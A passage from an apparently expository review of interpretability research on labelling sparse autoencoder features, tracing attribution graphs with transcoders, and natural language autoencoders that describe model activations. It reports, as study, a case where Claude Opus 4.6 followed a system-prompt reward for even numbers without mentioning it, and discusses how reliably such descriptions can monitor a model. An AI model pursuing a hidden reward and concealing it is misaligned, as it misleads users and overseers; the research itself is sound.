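Since 2023, much of the work has moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, and researchers have also changed the evidence they use to write labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the "business competition" feature that promotes the word "war", tried two ways of labelling a feature by its effect on the output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix and lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall most. The other amplifies the feature while the model reads a few dozen short texts, and records which token scores change. A language model then writes a label from the list of tokens.

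They tested each label against the feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model under study generated one set of texts with the labelled feature amplified and two other sets, each with a different random feature amplified. A judge then had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

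Labels based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test. For features in the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of the labels based on activating texts and for 55–57% of those based on effects. Labels based on both kinds of evidence reached about 66%. But the tests are lenient. "Names of fruit" and "food" would both pass the input test for the feature in the example, because the feature only has to activate more strongly on the intended sentences than on the others.

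Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 features for which both labels had passed the tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different but compatible sides of the feature, and for another 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. One of these features had the input label "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", but its output label was about self-reflection and purpose. Both labels passed, but two labels with so little in common can hardly both be full descriptions of the feature.

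A theoretical result supports testing a feature's effects directly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how a feature's activations vary with a model's outputs on ordinary texts does not in general determine what changing the feature will do. Two models can behave identically on the activations that ordinary texts produce and differ on those that an intervention creates. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

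They also tested two ways of predicting whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the right answer's score. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, were right in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit between activations and outputs were right in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance, perhaps because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for a feature that was active only earlier. A label written from texts that activate a feature also relies on activations, so it may tell us little about what the feature does.

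### Harder counterexamples and shared labels

One remedy for labels that are too broad is to test them on sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the label "names of fruit", these might be sentences about orange paint or Apple computers. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) take this approach in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. Their method then revises the label step by step, using a branching search over alternatives, and can produce labels with several parts. They report that this improved the labels and that the harder sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

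A label may pass a test of how well it describes a feature and still not distinguish that feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from two language models that researchers had labelled by hand, using only 235 different labels. 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 features in 18 layers had the label "plural nouns".

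Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information, but a label in this collection supplies only 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits leave $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features to choose from. An explanation such as "The model uses its plural-noun feature" therefore doesn't identify which feature is involved.

The shared label may be accurate for all 101 features, and it is unsurprising that a model carries information about plural nouns through many layers. The figures also come from a collection in which many labels concern singular and plural, so they may overstate the problem for features in general. But the labels left out differences that the researchers knew about. In their notes, the researchers describe some of the plural-noun features as active in algebra and others as active in scientific or coding contexts, so more specific labels were available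 for these features.

To detect labels that fit more than one feature, McCann proposes comparing each feature with others that are active on similar texts. A judge sees the feature's label and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only the other, and must say which text activates the labelled feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge should be right about 50% of the time. McCann has not yet run this test. He expects automatic labels to have this problem at least as often as labels written by experts, but his data cannot confirm this.

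Good scores also don't show that an autoencoder learned anything from training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which parts stayed random. On a test of how well labels predict activations, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count correct predictions on unseen texts as only moderate evidence for a label. For stronger evidence, they require tests on difficult counterexamples and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

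### Labels without example texts

All these methods depend on which texts researchers run through the model. In some of the dictionaries that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined, up to 29% of features seemed "dead" because no text in the dataset activated them. The team then built inputs from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and these inputs activated 62% of the seemingly dead features in the residual stream.

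Reading a feature's role directly from the weights avoids having to choose texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each feature's direction by the output matrix and check whether the ten tokens it promotes most belong together. The tokens must be spelled alike and have similar vectors, and the feature's effect must be concentrated on a few of them. For example, a feature that promotes "trust", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" passes.

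About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed Liu and Deng's test. The other features may still have meaning, because Liu and Deng set the threshold for each of their three measures at the median of one layer, so at most half of the features in that layer could pass. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they also deleted passing features one at a time and compared each with a feature of similar size that had failed. Deleting the passing feature changed the score of its top token more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

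Some features that fail may have effects that a list of tokens cannot show. Liu and Deng also calculate how a feature affects attention in the next layer, where it can change which positions a given position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. For instance, a feature might help the model match a verb to its subject without promoting any particular word. The short label "helps match verbs to their subjects" would describe this feature well, even though its token list would be useless as a label.

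In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. They add the direction to the model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to produce the feature's label from Neuronpedia, a public library of features. The model then labels features it has not seen, and a judge decides whether each new label agrees with Neuronpedia's.

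For features from layer 16 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the labels agreed for 52% of a broad test set and 56% of a set that met a stricter quality standard. Agreement was lower in later layers (about 25% in layer 53) and in smaller models. For the one-billion-parameter model, it ranged from about 4% to 20% on the same two kinds of test set, depending on the layer and the amount of training data.

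The direction evidently contains much of the information that example texts would provide. But the library's labels come from strongly activating texts, so a model trained to reproduce the labels may also learn their mistakes. Meng and colleagues therefore don't treat agreement with the library as proof that a label is correct. They also removed features whose activating texts had no coherent pattern, so their results don't show how the method handles features that are hard to describe.

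### Three reasons why a label may fail

A label can be inaccurate because whoever wrote it was careless, because the feature mixes several things, or because no short phrase describes the feature. A mixture is usually a fault in the chosen neuron or dictionary. Only the third cause would support Smolensky's claim that some processing has no exact description in concepts. All three can lead to the same low score, so an experiment has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart.

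Researchers can detect careless labelling by changing the evidence the labeller sees for the same feature. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) did this for image features in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. One feature responded to branches, but the images that activated it most strongly also contained birds, and the labeller wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When the researchers instead added the feature to a blank image and asked the model what it saw, it described a dense cluster of thin branches.

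The researchers examined the 300 features for which these two methods differed most. When the labeller saw whole images with the active regions highlighted, it described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. It did so in 23 cases when everything outside the active regions was hidden, and in none with the blank image. The features were the same throughout, so the labelling caused these errors. However, the blank-image method did worse than the usual one on most other measures.

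One can detect a mixture by sorting the activating texts into groups, labelling each group, and testing the combined list of labels on new texts. If a feature responds equally often to French text and to prime numbers, the label "French" covers half of its activations, and "French or prime numbers" covers them all. One can then look for another dictionary that separates the two. A poor label for a single neuron is weak evidence for Smolensky's claim, because another direction may have a simple and accurate label.

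A dictionary can also produce features with odd exceptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. A fruit feature might be inactive on "apple" because a separate apple feature already carries the information that an apple is a fruit. The label "names of fruit" would then be inaccurate for the fruit feature, even though the model may always treat apples as fruit.

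Showing that no short phrase exists is harder, because a long enough list can describe any finite set of texts. One would have to try longer and longer labels and test each on new texts. If the feature responds to a mixture of two or three things, accuracy should level off near 100% after a few additions to the label. If every new batch of texts required more exceptions, regardless of the dictionary and labeller used, that would be evidence that the feature has no short description. None of the experiments above does all of this.

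Failing to find a word for a feature doesn't show that the feature has no accurate short label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that methods based on the model's vocabulary may struggle with features that track a token's position in the text. A short phrase such as "active near the start of the text" could still describe such a feature accurately. The same applies to features that guide attention.

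Conversely, a dictionary full of well-labelled features wouldn't refute Smolensky, because sparse autoencoders may be biased towards features that are easy to label. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which a behaviour such as reasoning can take many forms but usually comes with the same few words. The autoencoder can then keep the signal for those words and suppress the more varied part of the behaviour. If a feature labelled "reasoning" responds only to words like "therefore", the label is careless but easy to correct. The more varied part might have no feature at all, which more accurate labels wouldn't fix.

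Even a label that correctly describes when a feature is active usually leaves out how strongly it activates. For example, "names of fruit" does not explain why the activation is 10 for one passage and 8 for another. Whether this omission matters depends on the rest of the network. To test this, one could replace every activation above zero with the feature's average activation and see whether the model's outputs change. If they do, an exact description would also have to explain the activation's strength.

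## What is lost when a computation is rewritten as a graph of labelled features?

A label describes one feature on its own, but an explanation of a model's answer also has to describe how features act on one another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, it does this partly by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, and partly through a direct learned association of "capital" and "Dallas" with "Austin".

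### Building a model that people can read

A sparse autoencoder shows what an activation contains, but not how the next MLP block transforms it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, which imitate the block by predicting its output from its input, using a few features from a large dictionary.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the transcoder computes

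$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

The list $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the features that take their input at layer $\ell$, and $\sigma$ sets strengths below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the sum of contributions from features at layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers. Training brings the predictions close to the real outputs $y^{\ell}$ and penalises the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

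Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run by itself. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer model and a transcoder of 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. But this figure is for the small model, and the transcoder for Haiku had a larger reconstruction error.

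To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. They calculate the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction, $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, and add it back as an "error node". They also copy the original model's attention weights. The corrected model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's, but this is no evidence that its features are right. If the real value is 10, the error node adds 2 when the transcoder predicts 8 and 9 when it predicts 1, so the total is 10 in both cases.

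### From Dallas to Austin

The attribution graph for a prompt has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the likely output tokens and the errors. An arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects the two on this prompt. With attention and rescaling held fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total input. To take invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.8 from an error node. The graph then accounts for 80% of the feature's input. The rest has no explanation, because no arrows lead into an error node.

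Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. By default this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. People then group related features into "supernodes". One of the Texas features, for example, is active on text about law and government in Texas. The simplified diagram omits the legal detail because it doesn't seem to matter for naming a capital, although it could matter on another prompt.

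In the finished diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin". Some arrows also run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", which would be the shortcut that skips "Texas".

All this describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland graph, the model answered "Sacramento".

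Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the manipulated features belong to the substitute model, whereas the answer comes from the original model. If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared, so the test is partly independent of the graph. The test is also coarse, because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once, pushed suppressed features to negative values instead of switching them off, and usually reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model uses something like the state to find the capital, but much weaker evidence for the individual arrows in the graph.

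The Dallas prompt was also chosen from the successful cases. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model does.

### Repeating the experiment

Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open models with many more places. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) covered all 50 states with Google's Gemma-2-2B. A program grouped the features by how they responded to a few related prompts. Birardi and Paulo then tried to redirect the model from each state's capital to every other state's, and succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Changing the same number of random features in the same layers succeeded for 0.7%, and changing the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their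 meaning, succeeded for 4.2%. The effect evidently depends on which concepts are changed, not just on the size of the change.

A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of city, state and capital features worked at the best strength found by a search. The controls used a similar search, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But some of the combinations change the features for the capital itself. Activating "say Sacramento" could produce the new answer even in a model that never used the state as a step, so not every success supports the two-step explanation. Results for other two-step questions ranged from 77.8% for the author of the book in which a character appears to 18.9% for the first name of a painting's artist.

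In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) studied the middle step by itself. They used 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. A language model sorted the labelled features into groups, and for 97 questions one group matched the right state or country. Suppressing this group generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activations made that answer more likely.

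Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. They used a language model to pick ten for human review, and found two of these interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork of the Flathead River", and features for rivers were already active when it wrote "Fork". These counts don't measure how often the graphs were correct, because a correct graph can be uninteresting. On arithmetic, the group labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found.

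In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered the capitals circuit in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. They traced the model's MLP neurons and grouped them automatically by which input tokens activated them and which outputs they promoted. Using the model's own neurons leaves no reconstruction error, but the method still treats nonlinear steps as linear near the given prompt. Even so, three models and two kinds of components have now led to much the same two-step account, so the Texas step is unlikely to be an artefact of one dictionary.

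### What no feature accounts for

The largest transcoder for Haiku has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the largest for the 18-layer model has 11.5%. In one case, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling and random capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

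Errors also build up along a path. If each feature in a chain of three gets 10% of its input from error nodes, only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the influence on the last feature traces back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score, which is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from errors (0.9 in this example), and a replacement score, which is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt (0.73 here). One of their graphs for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library for training these transcoders, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

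The errors can distort intervention experiments too. Suppose an activation is $h = Dz + b + e$, where $e$ is the part that the dictionary misses, and a researcher wants to change the feature strengths from $z$ to $z'$. Inserting $Dz' + b$ would make the change but also delete $e$, and either could affect the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the difference:

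$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

The graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention weights, because they take those weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A larger dictionary for the MLPs would not recover either explanation.

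### Features of the wrong size or shape

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a single feature for saying "during", but none was active on all twelve. The concept had split into several features, each active in certain contexts, and the features in larger transcoders were even narrower. Absorption, which left a fruit feature inactive on "apple" in an earlier example, can also produce a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

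A small dictionary might therefore have one feature for Texas, while a larger one has separate features for Texan law and Texan sport. Neither would be the definitive list of the model's concepts, because the level of detail depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Both lists can be accurate, just as the same object can be both a vehicle and a lorry, but this dependence on size makes it hard to tell whether an explanation generalises. Someone put together the Texas group for the Dallas prompt, and another question about Texas may activate different features even if the model handles both questions in the same way.

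Some structure in activations is a curved shape rather than a list of items. The helix that language models seem to use for addition includes a circle of last digits, on which 9 is next to both 8 and 0. Olah (2025) notes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that many separate features may approximate a curved shape accurately. Suppose that ten features point to evenly spaced places on a circle and only one may be active at a time. A point midway between two neighbouring features is 18° from each, so the error there is sin 18° ≈ 0.31 of the radius. With a hundred features, the error falls to 0.03 of the radius.

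The hundred labels would describe each point almost perfectly but would not show that the points lie on a circle. Olah counts this as a loss of simplicity, not of faithfulness. That seems right if the labels are only meant to describe what an activation contains. But if the model adds numbers by adding angles, someone with only the labels would have a long list of special cases and would not know that one method produces them all.

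### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Birardi and Paulo, found that sparse autoencoders can get similar scores for labels and reconstruction on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. A readable set of features therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything. One likely reason for the similar scores is that a random network still gives similar activations for similar inputs, so even an untrained network could have a feature that is active on the word "Texas".

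The Dallas swap is less open to this objection. A random network does not answer "Austin", so it has no two-step behaviour to redirect. The researchers also chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects, whereas the flexible maps used to find algorithms in untrained networks were trained to pass the swap test.

### The right output by another route

A transcoder with no reconstruction error at all could still misdescribe the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network that takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four units, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

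$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

A single unit in the second layer adds these four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced the network perfectly, but it used no features in the second layer. Some of its first-layer features detected entire inputs, such as $a = 1, b = -1, c = 1, d = -1$, and produced the final answer directly. A graph of this transcoder would therefore show a two-step computation as a single step.

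The features and the network can give different answers on new inputs. Suppose the lookup feature for the input above computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, and the other three inputs with a positive answer have features of the same kind. Together, the four features match the network on all sixteen training inputs. Now let $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. The network's first layer produces a 2 and three zeros, so its final output is 2 − 1 = 1, but all four features output 0.

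Training encourages such shortcuts because the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active, so an early feature that is already active can write to later layers while adding little to the penalty. The work offers some evidence that this also happens in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer did not have this imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the answer came from the first two layers.

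This evidence is indirect. Cross-layer features are meant to merge repeated steps, and such merging could explain it by shifting contributions to early layers without hiding any real step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. But Copenhagen and Denmark features there also seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, which the merged graph cannot show.

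The same doubt applies to the direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Dallas diagram. They may show a real shortcut, or a two-step path that the transcoder rewrote as one step. The swap supports the Texas step but does not test the shortcut. One could test it by holding the Texas features at the values they have for another state and checking whether "Dallas" still makes "Austin" more likely.

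Olah describes an even simpler failure. His original network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, and a transcoder trained on varied inputs learns the same method. But when the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that input, because training penalizes one active feature less than three. Suppose this feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and adds the result to the first three outputs. This is correct for the repeated input. But if $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the feature adds less to all three outputs, whereas in the original network only the first output changes.

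Olah tried training the transcoder to match the original's rates of change as well as its outputs. This removed the special feature in his example, though he presents the result as preliminary. He also doubts that the rates should match perfectly in a real model, where overlap between features affects them.

In real language models, researchers can make the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, and compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers, the effects in the two models diverged much more. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of steps.

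### Would larger dictionaries close the gap?

Better tools should bring the losses close to zero if today's tools are the only obstacle, but if Smolensky is right, some loss should remain as long as the description uses human concepts.

Better tools have so far reduced what is lost. Reconstruction error falls as transcoders grow. On one prompt, the replacement score rose from 0.37 with per-layer transcoders to 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder of the same total size. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, do less damage to a model's predictions without making the features harder to understand.

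But adding features helps less and less, and it makes some problems worse. As Ameisen and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, the features became more specific, and the effects of interventions matched those in the original model slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* concludes that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

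*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, without adding error nodes. The new images kept the overall composition and the placement of objects, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Smolensky might have expected this pattern of errors, because on his view a description in concepts would be accurate in outline but not in detail. The result is weak support for that view, though, because compression often loses fine detail first, whether or not it involves concepts.

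An error that stops shrinking could have other causes, such as poor training or too little data. An error that shrinks to zero would not refute Smolensky if the number of features kept growing, because with enough features every input could have its own, and the labels would just list the inputs. A fairer test would limit the size of the graph and require short labels to predict each feature well, then check whether better methods still reduce the error.

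Birardi and Paulo's figures for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B show how much accuracy a small graph currently loses. A hand-made diagram with 21 features in five groups has a replacement score of 0.30. Their automatic version, with 458 features in eight groups, scores 0.53. The score counts every feature outside the groups as unexplained, even if it has a good label, so some of what it counts as unexplained may be describable in concepts, but the description would be too long for a diagram.

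## Are free-text descriptions of a model's internal states true?

A graph of labelled features can only use the features in its dictionary, and readers still have to work out what those features mean together. A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. A language model receives an activation and writes a few sentences about it, for example that the text is a humorous rhyme that will probably end with "rabbit". These sentences are far easier to read than a graph, and that also makes them easier to believe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to several of Anthropic's Claude models.

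### From an activation to text and back

The autoencoder consists of two language models, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It is prompted to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt. The reconstructor turns the text alone back into an activation. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a trained linear map with an offset converts its final state into the reconstruction.

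Write $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the text and $\hat{h}(z)$ for the reconstruction. The text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's list of coefficients, and training tries to minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

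Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose activations were single numbers, and four of them were 2, 4, 6 and 8. Guessing the mean, 5, for each gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, or 5 on average. If the reconstructions are 4, 4, 7 and 7, the squared errors are 4, 0, 1 and 1, or 1.5 on average. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for the Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Because the measure squares errors, an FVE of 0.7 means the typical error is √0.3 ≈ 0.55 times an activation's typical distance from the mean.

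Training fails if it starts from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore began with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus saw only the text, so the verbalizer was first trained on another model's guesses about the processing.

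The loss does not require readable English. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the FVE rose. Training therefore also penalises the verbalizer for drifting from its warm-started version. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, the penalty compares the probabilities the two versions give each next token. Suppose the warm-started version would write a certain nonsense token one time in a million, and the trained version always writes it. The penalty for that token is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, whereas choosing a slightly different ordinary word adds very little to the penalty.

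The penalty seems to have worked. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE dropped only slightly. The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the text's meaning rather than on a code hidden in its wording.

### What English can express and a dictionary cannot

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only as a mixture of its own features, while text can relate concepts to one another and describe situations that no one listed in advance. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible 100-token descriptions, although nearly all of them are nonsense.

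An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its internal states referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. No single feature would obviously have suggested this problem with the training data.

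The same flexibility makes free text less trustworthy. A sparse autoencoder computes a feature's strength with a simple fixed formula, so the strength is a fact about the activation even if the label is wrong. The verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge and writing habits, so it can draw inferences that the model under study never drew, or make things up. Tests of causal abstraction have a similar problem, because a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation it is supposed to find in the network.

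Even a perfect score for fraction of variance explained (FVE) would not show that the text accurately describes the activation in terms of concepts. A text that listed every number in the activation would get a perfect score of 1 without naming any concepts.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference $\Delta$ to the real activation with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

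$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

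This is weak evidence of a plan, since adding a "mouse" direction might make the word more likely in any text. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, odd answers became more common than when they added a random direction. The edit introduced no new number, so it can't have worked by making one more likely. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

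Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits changed the model's behaviour, but conclude only that the state influences the choice. The difference vector encodes the content of the edit, so the model may simply react as if its prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. The state could have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, because all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

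### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld object mainly to the training objective. They imagine a description that says an activation occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to find the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim might too. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, the score depends only on where it moves the reconstructed vector, whether or not the claim is true. A description can therefore identify a state without correctly describing its role.

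A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee a true description, but the two may still be related. An activation that carries a plan to soften bad news probably differs from one that merely follows an apology. If so, a true description of the activation's role would also help to identify it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect the same order if the reconstruction depended only on how close each claim is to the topic. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims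 about the model's processing.

In the single-author draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) compared how well one released autoencoder could distinguish the right description of an activation from unrelated descriptions and from near-copies with one claim changed. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the test selected the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one. It selected the right description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", while leaving at least 96% of the text unchanged. The test selected the original over these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the result is compatible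 with guessing.

Private wording does not explain the result, because rewriting the text without changing its meaning produced a loss of only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. But the test depends on the verbalizer's original text being true. If the original claim was made up, the test compares two false claims, and we should expect a score near 50%.

### Invented details

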